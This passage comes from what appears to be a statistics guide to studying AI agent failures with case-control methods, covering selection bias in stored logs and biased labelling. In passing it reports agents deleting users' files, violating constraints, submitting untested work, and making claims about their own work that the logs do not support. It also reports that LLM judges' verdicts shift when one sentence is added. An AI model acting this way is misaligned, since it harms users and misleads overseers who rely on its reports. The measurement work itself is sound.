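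Common failures cause a second, less obvious problem. Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 runs on hard tasks and 2,000 on easy ones, and a misleading error message appears in exactly half the runs in each group.

| | Failed with the message | Failed without it | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 800 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| Easy tasks | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
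| All tasks | 1,300 of 2,000 | 700 of 2,000 | 1.86 | 3.45 |

Difficulty is not a confounder here, because the message is equally common on hard and easy tasks. Yet the odds ratio is 4.00 in each group and 3.45 overall. Statisticians call such a measure non-collapsible. The risk ratio is collapsible, so its overall value of 1.86 is a weighted average of the two groups' values, 1.60 and 2.50.

Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, traces the effect to the runs that did not fail (in his case, people who stayed healthy). Hard tasks make up half of all runs with the message and half of all runs without it. Among the runs that did not fail, they make up 29% of those with the message and 38% of those without it. The odds ratio uses the runs that did not fail as its denominators, and these have different shares of hard tasks even though the original groups had the same share.

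Many analysts test for confounding by adjusting for a variable and checking whether the estimate changes. Here they would see the odds ratio rise from 3.45 to 4.00 and wrongly conclude that task difficulty had distorted the result. In Pearce's example, where 22.5% of people get the disease, adjusting for sex raises the odds ratio only from 2.43 to 2.50. He considers the problem trivial unless the odds are very large in some subgroup. Such odds are unusual in epidemiology but quite normal on a benchmark with hard tasks.

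Pearce's main point is that a case-control result is collapsible when the quantity it estimates is collapsible. If the controls are drawn from all runs at the start, the result is collapsible. If they are drawn from runs still under way, it is not quite collapsible, but the distortion is smaller than with controls drawn from runs that did not fail. When failure is rare, the distortion is negligible whichever controls are used.

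### Logistic regression

A two-by-two table handles one exposure. To study several at once, or to adjust for task difficulty, investigators usually fit a logistic model:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ

Here *p* is the probability that a run fails, and each *x* is a feature of the run, such as whether it contains a blocked command (1 if so, 0 if not). The intercept β₀ is the log odds of failure when every *x* is zero. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the odds ratio for *x*₁ with the other variables held fixed. In the invented population, with the block as the only variable, β₀ is −4.814 and β₁ is 1.577, so the odds ratio is 4.84.

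The model predicts failure from exposure, while a case-control study samples runs by whether they failed, so it might seem that the model cannot apply. But suppose the study includes a fraction *s*₁ of the failures and a fraction *s*₀ of the other runs. For runs with any given values of *x*, the odds of failure in the sample are then *s*₁/*s*₀ times the odds in the population. On the log scale, multiplying becomes adding:

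ln(odds in the sample) = [β₀ + ln(*s*₁/*s*₀)] + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ

The intercept changes and every other coefficient stays the same, as long as *s*₁ and *s*₀ do not depend on the exposures. Picking exemplary successes violates this condition and badly biases the other coefficients.

*Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) showed that an analyst can fit a logistic model to case-control data as if the study had followed people forward in time, and still get valid odds ratios and large-sample standard errors. Breslow, Robins and Wellner note that this holds for any distribution of the exposures.

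The fitted intercept on its own is misleading. With 1,340 cases and 1,340 controls it comes out at −0.515, which implies that 37% of sessions without a block fail and 74% of those with one. King and Zeng give the correction:

corrected β₀ = fitted β₀ − ln{[(1 − τ) / τ] × [*ȳ* / (1 − *ȳ*)]}

where τ is the share of failures in the population and *ȳ* their share in the sample. With τ = 0.0134 and *ȳ* = 0.5, the term to subtract is 4.299, and the intercept returns to −4.814. The model then gives the same risks as Cornfield's calculation, 0.8% and 3.8%. The correction is for controls drawn from runs that did not fail, and it needs a trustworthy figure for τ.

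King and Zeng also describe an alternative, weighting the cases by τ/*ȳ* and the controls by (1 − τ)/(1 − *ȳ*). This works somewhat better when the model has the wrong form, for instance if the effect of session length is not a straight line on the log-odds scale. But weighting makes the usual standard errors badly wrong, so the analyst has to compute them differently.

### How many controls to read

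An odds ratio from a sample is uncertain, and the uncertainty is easiest to handle on the log scale. Let *a* and *c* be the numbers of cases with and without the exposure, and *b* and *d* the numbers of controls with and without it. The standard error of the log odds ratio is approximately

√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

The smallest of the four counts contributes most to the standard error of the log odds ratio, which is 0.090 for counts of 680, 235, 660 and 1,105 runs. Taking ln 4.84 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and exponentiating both ends gives the 95% interval of 4.1 to 5.8 quoted earlier.

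Adding controls shrinks 1/*b* and 1/*d* but leaves 1/*a* and 1/*c* unchanged. A common rule is that *r* controls per case give *r*/(*r* + 1) of the precision of unlimited controls, where precision is one over the squared standard error. That is 50% with one control per case, 80% with four and 83% with five, which is why textbooks often advise stopping at four. The rule is exact only when the exposure is equally common among cases and controls. In the invented population, blocks are much rarer among controls than among cases, so extra controls add more precision than the rule implies.

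| Controls per case | Transcripts to read | Precision by the rule | Actual precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,680 | 50% | 37% | 4.1 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 4,020 | 67% | 54% | 4.2 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 6,700 | 80% | 70% | 4.3 to 5.5 |
| 10 | 14,740 | 91% | 85% | 4.3 to 5.4 |

Even so, going from one control per case to ten means reading 12,000 more transcripts for a modest gain. King and Zeng suggest starting with equal numbers and adding controls until the interval is narrow enough. They rarely see a reason to go beyond two to five per case.

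Studies that test many behaviours at once can benefit from more than four controls per case. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* that the advice to stop at four assumes the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing thousands of associations requires a much stricter threshold, at which extra controls add more power. This could apply to an investigator who uses a script to count thousands of command patterns in stored logs, where adding another control takes little extra work.

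When there are few failures, the odds ratio stays imprecise no matter how many controls are added. With 20 failures, 10 of them exposed, an odds ratio of 4.84 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 11.6 even if the investigator knew the exposure of every other run.

### A comparison of 32 transcripts

Published comparisons of agent runs are often much smaller than this. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of SWE-agent, a system that tries to fix reported bugs in software projects. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted them anyway. The researchers then checked 16 failed and 16 successful runs for cases where the agent recognised a gap in its knowledge but still submitted. They found this pattern in 4 of the failures and 1 of the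 successes.

The odds ratio is (4/12) ÷ (1/15) = 5, slightly higher than the one for blocked commands. But the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/4 + 1/1 + 1/12 + 1/15) = 1.18, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 51. The data are compatible with the pattern halving the odds of failure or multiplying them by fifty. Most of the uncertainty comes from the single successful run with the pattern. With two such runs, the odds ratio would have been 2.3, and with none it would have been infinite.

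Five of the 32 runs contain the pattern. If it had nothing to do with failure, at least four of those five would still be failures about one time in six. If the pattern's true rate is 25% in failed runs and 6% in successful ones, a study would need roughly 60 or 70 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The counts are also unreliable. A language model labelled the transcripts, and the pattern depends on the most detailed of the three levels of labels. At that level, the three models tested matched a human on only 31% to 36% of 36 quotations, and two humans agreed with each other on 30% of 90.

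Gao and colleagues rightly present the comparison as exploratory. The pattern is plausible and worth counting in a few hundred more runs. If the result holds in those runs, the odds ratio will still need to be converted into failure risks. For an agent that fails half the time, an odds ratio of 5 with these shares means a failure risk of 80% with the pattern and 44% without it, or a risk ratio of 1.8.

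### Runs that share a task

All the intervals so far, and the standard way of fitting a logistic model, assume that each run is a separate piece of evidence. Benchmark runs often violate this assumption because researchers run an agent many times on each task. If the four failures with the submit-anyway pattern had all been attempts at one task that needed a server the agent could not start, they would mostly have been evidence about that task. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their 32 runs from different tasks.

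A rule of thumb shows how much repetition can cost. If each task contributes *m* runs, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike runs on the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than any other two) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 2,680 sessions in the case-control sample came from 134 tasks with 20 runs each, and ρ were 0.3. The factor would be 6.7, and the sample would be worth only about 400 independent runs. The interval around 4.84 would widen from 4.1–5.8 to about 3.1–7.6. The rule is rough for an odds ratio, and it fits best when the exposure also depends mainly on the task, as an ambiguous instruction does.

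The odds ratio may not change, so the usual output doesn't show the problem. One remedy is to resample whole tasks instead of single runs. The analyst draws 134 tasks at random, allowing repeats, takes all of their runs, recomputes the odds ratio, and does this several thousand times. The spread of the results reflects how much the odds ratio depends on which tasks were sampled. Even this is unreliable with only five or ten tasks, and adding new tasks is better than rerunning the same ones.

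## Which transcripts reach the data set

An investigator can draw controls at random from all 100,000 sessions only if all 100,000 transcripts still exist. Usually she gets only the ones that remain, and several things can remove a transcript between the start of a run and its arrival in her data set.

| Filter | When it acts | How it can depend on what happened in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in by users | Before the run | Only indirectly, through the kind of user who agrees |
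| Crashes | During the run | A failure that takes down the machine can destroy the log |
| Monitor flags | During or just after the run | An alert about a refused command marks the transcript for storage |
| User reports | Hours or days later | Users report failures they can see and care about |
| Retention rules | Weeks later | The company deletes ordinary logs and keeps flagged ones |
| Privacy deletion | Any time afterwards | A user whose agent exposed a password asks the company to erase the log |
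| Publication | Months later | Somebody has to think the run is worth writing about |

Users opt in before anyone knows how the run will go, so opt-in mostly changes whom the results apply to. The later filters are more dangerous because whether they keep a transcript can depend on both the agent's behaviour and whether the run failed. The resulting distortion is called selection bias.

### Why flagged runs mislead

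In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Here, one arrow runs from the blocked command to the stored transcript, because the monitor flags refused commands. Another runs from the failure to the stored transcript, because the company keeps failures for review. Storage is therefore a collider, a variable that two others both influence.

A confounder such as task difficulty affects both whether a command is blocked and whether the run fails. An investigator can account for it by comparing runs on equally hard tasks. A collider, such as whether the transcript is stored, is affected by both, and holding it constant creates an association between blocked commands and failure. An investigator who has only stored transcripts is already holding storage constant.

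The effect can be large even when the two causes are unrelated. Suppose 10% of the 100,000 sessions are expensive, and expensive sessions fail as often as cheap ones. An expensive session has a 50% chance of setting off a spending alert, and a failed session has a 60% chance of setting off a safety alert. The company also picks 5% of all sessions at random. It stores a transcript if the session sets off either alert or is picked at random.

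| | Failed | Did not fail | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, all sessions | 134 | 9,866 | 1.3% |
| Cheap, all sessions | 1,206 | 88,794 | 1.3% |
| Expensive, stored | 109 | 5,180 | 2.1% |
| Cheap, stored | 748 | 4,440 | 14.4% |

The odds ratio for failure in expensive sessions, compared with cheap ones, is 1 among all sessions but 0.12 among the stored ones. An investigator with only the stored transcripts might conclude that spending more money makes agents much less likely to fail. But expensive sessions can be stored without failing because they set off the spending alert, while cheap ones are stored only if they fail or are drawn at random. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's bias, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. Someone with two diseases has two reasons to be in hospital, so diseases that are unrelated in the general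 population can look related among hospital patients.

### The bias factor

The size of the distortion follows from four inclusion probabilities:

- *s*₁ for exposed cases
- *s*₂ for unexposed cases
- *s*₃ for exposed controls
- *s*₄ for unexposed controls

With the cell names used for Cornfield's argument, the data set contains on average *s*₁*a* exposed failures, *s*₂*c* unexposed failures, *s*₃*b* exposed successes and *s*₄*d* unexposed successes. Its odds ratio is

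(*s*₁*a* × *s*₄*d*) / (*s*₂*c* × *s*₃*b*) = (*ad* / *bc*) × (*s*₁*s*₄) / (*s*₂*s*₃)

The first term on the right is the true odds ratio and the second is the bias factor.

Suppose the company stores all the failures in the invented population, 30% of the successes with a blocked command (because its monitor flags many of them) and 10% of the other successes. The data set then holds 680 exposed and 660 unexposed failures, with 5,196 exposed and 8,134 unexposed successes. The bias factor is (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.3), or one third, so the odds ratio drops from 4.84 to 1.61. The 95% interval, 1.4 to 1.8, is narrow but doesn't contain the true value. Under the same selection, a behaviour with a true odds ratio of 2 would have an estimated odds ratio of about 0.7, so a real risk factor would look protective.

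The same formula gives a bias factor of 2 for the exemplary controls in the previous section, where the reviewer accepted 40% of the successes with a block and 80% of those without one.

Some filters leave the odds ratio unchanged. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, as it does by design in a case-control study, then *s*₁ = *s*₂ and *s*₃ = *s*₄, and the factor is 1. The factor is also 1 if inclusion depends only on the exposure. Two filters in sequence can also leave the odds ratio unchanged. For example, if crashes destroy half of the logs that contain a blocked command, and a retention rule then deletes 90% of successes regardless of blocks, the odds ratio is still 4.84. But when either of two independent reasons is enough to store a transcript, as with the two alerts above, the factor is always below 1.

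### Logs of successes and failures

Public data sets differ widely in how they select runs. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 363,624 tasks from 40,565 public GitHub repositories. A task can have several sessions, and the 635,886 sessions contain about 28 million tool calls. GitHub runs agents on its own servers and displays their logs on public repositories, so the researchers could copy the logs without asking developers to opt in. They also included sessions that ended in an error or produced code that nobody accepted.

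AgentLogs leaves out private repositories, agents that ran on developers' own machines, and repositories with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). These omissions mainly limit whom the results apply to. The collection also lacks repositories that their owners had deleted or made private by September 2026. Whether a repository is missing for this reason could depend on whether the agent failed, since an owner whose agent had just published a password might well delete the repository or make it private.

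Sessions with missing logs stay in the data set as rows without log entries. The averages that Richards and colleagues report imply about 11,000 such sessions, or just under 2% of the total. These sessions could still be a large share of the failures if failures are rare.

The definition of a session can also change. From 24 November to 8 December 2025, code review requests made up 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions, but they were rare outside that period. GitHub seems to have briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. Anyone drawing controls from those two weeks should first check whether a code review could have produced the failure under study.

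SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions by Baumann and colleagues, includes a transcript only if the developer installed a logging tool, Entire, and saved the session's work to the project's history. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's output. Baumann and colleagues say that this probably makes the agents look more successful than they are, and Richards and colleagues make the same criticism.

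The lost failures bias the odds ratio only if the share of failures lost differs with and without the exposure, as with failures that a judge misses. Suppose developers save their work after 50% of failures without a blocked command but after only 25% of failures with one, perhaps because a block leads to a bigger mess. If they save it equally often after successes with and without a blocked command, the bias factor is 0.5 and the odds ratio falls from 4.84 to 2.42.

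Filters can also make agents appear to change. Between the April and September 2026 releases of SWE-chat, the share of agent-written code that survived into the saved versions rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The agents may have improved, but the collection also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%.

### Failures without a denominator

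A collection that contains only failures is called a case series in medicine. It has no controls, so *s*₃ and *s*₄ are both zero, the bias factor is undefined, and no statistical adjustment can produce an odds ratio.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) presents a case series drawn from public pages where users report problems with coding tools. A vote among three language models cut 16,586 reports to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of those as safety failures. Of these failures, 40.4% involved constraint violations and 24.5% involved destructive operations, such as deleting a user's files.

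More than 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. Whether that share is high depends on how often people use agents for these tasks. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), 33% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 were spent fixing broken code and 14% operating software, which includes configuring it. These tasks may therefore have made up nearly half of all sessions. The categories don't match exactly and the failure reports also cover other tools, so this comparison can't give a reliable estimate of the risk.

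Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate the probability of failure for each type of task. But they also conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with the agent's autonomy, which their data cannot show.

The same problem affects severity. Of the 547 failures, 150 (27%) were graded critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm. In the earlier study of developers' pushback, which started from whole sessions, only 0.07% of episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The definitions differ, but much of the gap is probably because people rarely file a public report about a small annoyance.

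Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events in *The Agent Incident Registry*, including security researchers' demonstrations as well as real accidents and attacks. They warn that none of their counts estimates how often agents fail, partly because people seldom report safeguards that worked. In the 336 records where a generative AI system itself acted, somebody suffered real harm in 8% of those involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. Separating the records by how each event became public weakens this apparent evidence against autonomy.

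| How the event became public | Real harm, assistants | Real harm, fully autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or failure in actual use | 6 of 7 | 30 of 33 |
| Security disclosure or research demonstration | 1 of 76 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 7 of 83 | 32 of 59 |

Most records about assistants come from researchers who found a weakness before anyone got hurt, while more than half of those about autonomous agents come from actual use. Among records from actual use, 86% of those about assistants and 91% of those about autonomous agents involve harm. How an event becomes public depends heavily on whether it hurt anybody, so comparing only records that became public the same way holds another collider constant, and the similar shares don't show that autonomy is harmless. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm, and removing them raises the overall share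 with harm from 24% to 31%.

Researchers can still use a case series to identify exposures to study and find gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an attacker, so the set does not cover the kind of failure seen in the 92 registry events that had none.

Adding controls could turn a case series into a case-control study. But AgentLogs would be a poor source of controls for the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, because many of those failures happened on developers' own machines.

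### What developers publish about their own logs

The companies that run agents can best avoid these problems because they can see all the traffic. Some have published analyses of their deployment logs, but mostly to study how people use agents and how much computing the agents need.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analyzed a sample of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from 3.2 million users, drawn only from US regions in the first week of June 2026. To protect confidentiality, the researchers did not collect prompts, outputs, source code or the arguments of tool calls. They could tell that a tool call failed in 9% of turns (a turn is one user request and everything the agent does in response), but not whether the agent had tried to write outside its folder. A study of unsafe actions could use this data as the denominator for a rate, but would have to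 find the unsafe actions in another source.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls at random from customers' use of the company's models through its API. A language model judged 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible. Sampling tool calls at random overrepresents sessions with many calls. In the data of Liu and colleagues, the median session has 13 tool calls and the busiest tenth have at least 111. If calls were sampled at random from those sessions, each sampled call would be more than eight times as likely to come from a particular session with 111 calls as from one with 13.

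Anthropic notes that long workflows are over-represented in this way. The usual correction is to weight each call by one over the number of calls in its session, but the company could not reliably link calls into sessions. It also dropped groups of similar actions that involved too few calls or customers, so an unusual failure at one customer would not appear in the published results. It suspects that many of the apparent data thefts were tests, which would belong to a different source population, like the sessions in sealed containers in the previous section.

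Anthropic's later study of expertise uses about 400,000 whole sessions from about 235,000 people. It covers only interactive use, though Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. The analysis of success also leaves out the 7.7% of sessions in which a language model found no clear goal after reading the whole transcript. This may exclude some failures. In SWE-chat, one of the most common problems among the 50 lowest-rated sessions was that the user stopped the agent before it had produced anything useful, and some sessions like these may look as if they had no goal.

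### Preventing and correcting the bias

The best protection is to choose a random sample before any monitor, user or reviewer has looked at the runs. The company could pick 2% of sessions as they start and exempt their transcripts from the normal retention rules. If users later ask it to delete some of these transcripts, it should at least count the deletions. A 2% sample of the invented population gives about 2,000 transcripts, about 360 of which contain a blocked command.

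These can serve as controls drawn from all runs at the start. If a script also checks every session for failures before the company deletes anything, the study recovers the risk ratio of 4.69. The sample will contain only about 27 failures, too few to serve as the cases but enough for a rough check on the monitors. If only 9 of the 27 were flagged, the monitors are probably missing most failures.

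When a company cannot keep a random sample of full transcripts for long, it should record why it stored each one and the probability of storing a run of that kind. The analyst can then weight each stored run by the inverse of that probability. In the example with the bias factor of one third, each stored success with a blocked command counts as 1/0.3 = 3.33 runs, and each other stored success counts as 10. The weighted totals are 17,320 and 81,340, the same as in the full population, and the odds ratio is again 4.84.

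Weighting gives accurate results only if the probabilities are accurate. If the analyst believes that the company stored 25% of the successes with a block, when it really stored 30%, the odds ratio comes out at 4.03. Very small probabilities also make the result unstable, because one run stored with a probability of 0.1% counts as a thousand runs. Weighting can't correct for runs that had no chance of being stored, such as the abandoned sessions in SWE-chat, because there are no transcripts to weight.

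If nobody recorded the probabilities, the analyst can still calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose she knows that the data set contains every failure, and believes that successes with a blocked command were between one and five times as likely to be stored as other successes. If the observed odds ratio is 1.61, the true one could then be anywhere from 1.61 to 8.06.

Baumann and colleagues make a similar calculation for success ratings in SWE-chat, which average 73.2 out of 100. Nobody knows what share of all sessions were abandoned, but if it were 10% and each abandoned session deserved a score of zero, the average would be 65.9. If it were 30%, the average would be 51.2.

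Bounds can be very wide when failures are rare. For example, the invented population could include another 2,000 sessions with no logs, about the same share as in AgentLogs. The odds ratio would be 1.2 if all of them failed without a blocked command and 19 if all of them failed after a blocked command. If the analyst can show that at most a tenth of them failed, the range shrinks to between 3.4 and 6.4. She may be able to show this with records outside the transcript, such as whether the user accepted the agent's work, which is a good reason to keep a row for every session even when its log is gone.

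## Measuring behaviour when the record depends on the outcome

After selecting failed runs and controls, the investigator has to determine which of them contain the exposure. A transcript may hold hundreds of commands, results and messages, which she reduces to a few columns, such as whether the session contained a blocked command. Some errors are inevitable. They are most dangerous when their rate differs between failed and successful runs, and several ordinary features of agent logs make that likely.

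### Turning transcripts into exposures

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as a script that marks every session where a tool result contains the words "permission denied". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used rules to sort 355,942 tool calls from the first release of SWE-chat into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Of these calls, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions. A rule marks the same text the same way whether the run succeeded or failed. But it misses refusals that are worded differently, and it may match text in a file that the agent was only reading.

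Behaviours that a script can't recognise require a codebook, which is a list of behaviours with instructions on what counts as each. For "gave up on the permitted route", for example, the instructions must specify whether stopping after a single attempt counts. People or an LLM judge then check every run against the codebook, ideally quoting the step that justifies each label.

A codebook written in advance contains only what its author thought of. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, present AutoTraceGT, a system that builds a codebook from the transcripts themselves. It follows grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers label incidents, group the labels, and keep sampling until new material adds no new groups. In AutoTraceGT, language models do the work:

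1. One model reads a transcript in chunks of 50 messages and attaches labels of two to five words to what happens, each with a quotation.
2. Another groups the labels from a batch of 30 transcripts into categories and notes how the categories are related.
3. A third compares the new categories with the existing codebook and adds, merges, splits or flags them, merging where it can. The process stops when additions make up less than 20% of its changes for two rounds in a row.
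4. The last one writes an account of why runs succeed or fail.

On three benchmarks, the resulting codebooks covered 75%, 74% and 91% of the failure types that human experts had listed. They also contained 17 categories that the experts had not listed. Two annotators accepted all 17 as real behaviours and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one of them, the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. Building a codebook with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91.

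Lu and colleagues then marked each category as present or absent in each run, added features for related categories that occur together, and fitted a regression model with failure as the outcome. They list six of the coefficients. The odds ratios below are valid only if the model is logistic.

| Runs | Behaviour | Coefficient | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (software repair) | Uses a sweeping workaround | +4.10 | 60 |
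| SWE-agent | Looks around, then builds a minimal example that reproduces the bug | −1.82 | 0.16 |
| Go-Browse (web browsing) | Clicks a visible control | −2.59 | 0.08 |
| Go-Browse | Clicks a control and closes the task without checking | +3.28 | 27 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Acts after getting consent and reconciling the records | −0.99 | 0.37 |
| τ-bench | Finds a payment error late and escalates | +1.64 | 5.2 |

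The figure of 27 is easy to misread because a run that clicks a control and closes without checking also counts as a run that clicks a control, so the two coefficients have to be added. The sum is +0.69, or about twice the odds of failure. Closing without checking may also have its own coefficient, which would have to be added too. The list gives no standard errors, so the precision of these numbers is unknown. Finding a payment error late and escalating is nearly a description of the failure itself.

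### Testing candidates in new runs

The model for the SWE-agent runs has 68 features and 396 runs. Even if none of the features were related to failure, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four significant results on average. The same problem arises in any search of a codebook for risk factors, and it is worse when the categories were developed from the same runs.

The remedy is to look for candidates in one set of runs and test them in another. Suppose she explores half of her sessions, picks the five most promising behaviours, and tests only those in the other half. She then has five tests to correct for instead of 68. She should also report the odds ratios from the second half. Those from the first half are probably exaggerated, because she picked them for being large.

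She still has to correct for the five tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests, so each behaviour needs a p-value below 0.01. With all 68 features, the threshold would have been 0.0007. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. With thousands of candidates, many researchers prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which accepts some false findings but limits their expected share among the results that pass.

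Lu and colleagues tested whether they could predict failure in runs separate from those used to build the codebook. They built the codebook from training runs, hid the outcomes from the models that did the coding, and labelled only the first half of each run. A classifier using GPT-5-mini's codebook then predicted which of the new runs would fail. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.62 on τ-bench, 0.75 on Go-Browse and 0.77 on SWE-agent.

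So the categories help predict failure in new runs. But on SWE-agent, a classifier given only which of ten clusters of similar text a run belonged to also scored 0.77, which suggests that much of the signal there doesn't depend on the categories. Lu and colleagues also split the data by run. When a benchmark has several runs per task, splitting by task is better, because otherwise a quirk of one task can appear in both halves and be mistaken for a general pattern.

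None of this corrects for biased records. If transcripts of failed runs record a behaviour more reliably than transcripts of successful runs, that bias will be present in both halves, and the p-value may be tiny.

### Checking agreement

The usual way to check labels is to have two coders label the same runs independently. Simple agreement can mislead, because two coders who both say "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

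κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked an LLM judge that decided whether an agent's claims about its work had support in the log. On 99 claims, the judge and a human agreed 56% of the time. The judge accepted 67% of the claims and the human 36%, so they would have agreed on 45% by chance, and

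κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

The disagreements were also lopsided. In 37 of the 44, the judge gave the agent credit and the human did not. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's verdicts.

A study of risk factors needs to measure agreement between the judge and human experts separately for failed and successful runs. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reports a similar comparison between two conditions of an experiment with agents in a reconstructed pharmaceutical company. In one condition, the agents could see every file available to an employee in that job. In the other, they could see only the files an expert had picked for the task. An LLM judge that did not know the condition graded the work, and experts rechecked 240 of its grades. They agreed with 92.5% of the grades in one condition and 95.0% in the other. A large difference would have suggested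 that the grading favoured one condition.

### Recall bias

A mother whose baby was born with a malformation may search her memory of the pregnancy for an explanation. She may remember a fever or a few tablets that the mother of a healthy baby has forgotten. The tablets would then look dangerous even if both groups of mothers took them equally often. Epidemiologists call this recall bias. They try to avoid it by choosing controls who have another illness, and so also have a reason to search their memories, or by using records made before anyone fell ill.

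How much a transcript contains, and how carefully people read it, can depend on how the run ended, even though the software writes the transcript during the run.

Suppose the records show 95% of the blocked commands in failed sessions but only 70% of those in successful ones, and never show a block that didn't happen. In the invented population, the investigator would count:

- among the failures, 0.95 × 680 = 646 sessions with a block and 694 without
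- among the other sessions, 0.70 × 17,320 = 12,124 with a block and 86,536 without

The odds ratio is then

(646 / 694) ÷ (12,124 / 86,536) = 6.64

instead of 4.84. An exposure that was equally common but had nothing to do with failure would get an odds ratio of 1.43.

Measurement error that differs between failed and successful transcripts is called differential misclassification. When the error is the same in both groups, the odds ratio for a binary exposure usually moves towards 1.

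| Blocks found in failed sessions | Blocks found in successful sessions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.84 |
| 95% | 95% | 4.65 |
| 70% | 70% | 3.93 |
| 95% | 70% | 6.64 |
| 70% | 95% | 2.75 |

Improving the records for only one group can therefore do more harm than leaving them poor for both. An investigator who missed 30% of the blocks in both groups would get 3.93 and could fairly say that the real association was probably stronger. If she improved her records only for the failures, she would get 6.64 and overstate the association.

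An ordinary agreement check would hardly reveal the problem. In her sample of 1,340 cases and 1,340 controls, the records would be wrong about only 105 sessions. Agreement with a perfect coder would be 96% and kappa would be 0.91, which most researchers would consider excellent.

Equal error does not always pull the odds ratio towards 1. With three levels, such as no block, one block and several, it can push the middle level's odds ratio away from 1. The odds ratio can also move away from 1 when the same judge labels both the exposure and the outcome, because it may get both wrong in the same session. Suppose blocks occur in 18% of sessions and are unrelated to failure. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of the successful sessions as both failed and blocked, the odds ratio would be about 5 instead of 1. Confirming the failures by hand removes this error.

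### Logs and readers that favour one group

Many programs log more detail after an error. If an agent's software does this, and only the detailed log includes refused commands, the record of refused commands will be more complete for failed sessions, since they usually contain more errors. The odds ratio will then be too high, as in the example of 95% and 70%.

Long transcripts have the opposite problem. Companies may cut them to save storage, and investigators may cut them to fit a judge's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* found that failed runs tend to be longer, so they lose more. This leaves successful runs with fuller records and makes the odds ratio too low, as in the last row of the table. A log that keeps only the last 200 steps loses early blocks, while one that keeps only the first 200 loses late ones.

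The bias from summaries is harder to predict. Some agents replace the older part of a long run with a summary to keep working, which also removes more from long runs. But if a model writes the summary after the run has ended, it may keep a blocked command in a failed run because the block seems to explain the failure, and drop the same event from a successful run. The failed runs then have the fuller record, which biases the estimated link between blocked commands and failure upwards.

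Reviewers also often read failed runs more closely than successful ones. Someone who wants to know why an agent deleted a database will go through every step, but may spend two minutes on a session that caused no trouble. They therefore notice more blocked commands, ignored warnings and odd decisions in the failed runs, which again makes the odds ratio too high. The same happens if an LLM judge makes several passes over each failure and only one over each success.

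### Judges who know the outcome

Telling a judge how a run ended can change which behaviours it finds, even if it reads every transcript equally closely. This probably overstates the link between failure and behaviours that sound like mistakes, since the judge has a reason to look for them in failed runs. The judge may also be readier to credit successful runs with behaviours that sound careful, such as testing before submitting, which would make those behaviours look more protective than they are.

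False positives matter most for rare behaviours. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5% of sessions and is unrelated to failure. If a judge wrongly marks it as present in 10% of the failed sessions that lack it, and in 2% of the successful sessions that lack it, the measured odds ratio will be 2.3, although the true ratio is 1.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Grounded but Not Immune* how easily a model's judgement of an agent run shifts. They used four models as judges on five sets of runs. Each judge had the full transcript and tools for checking the result, such as access to the database the agent had worked on. It judged each run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion, and the judge gave three more verdicts.

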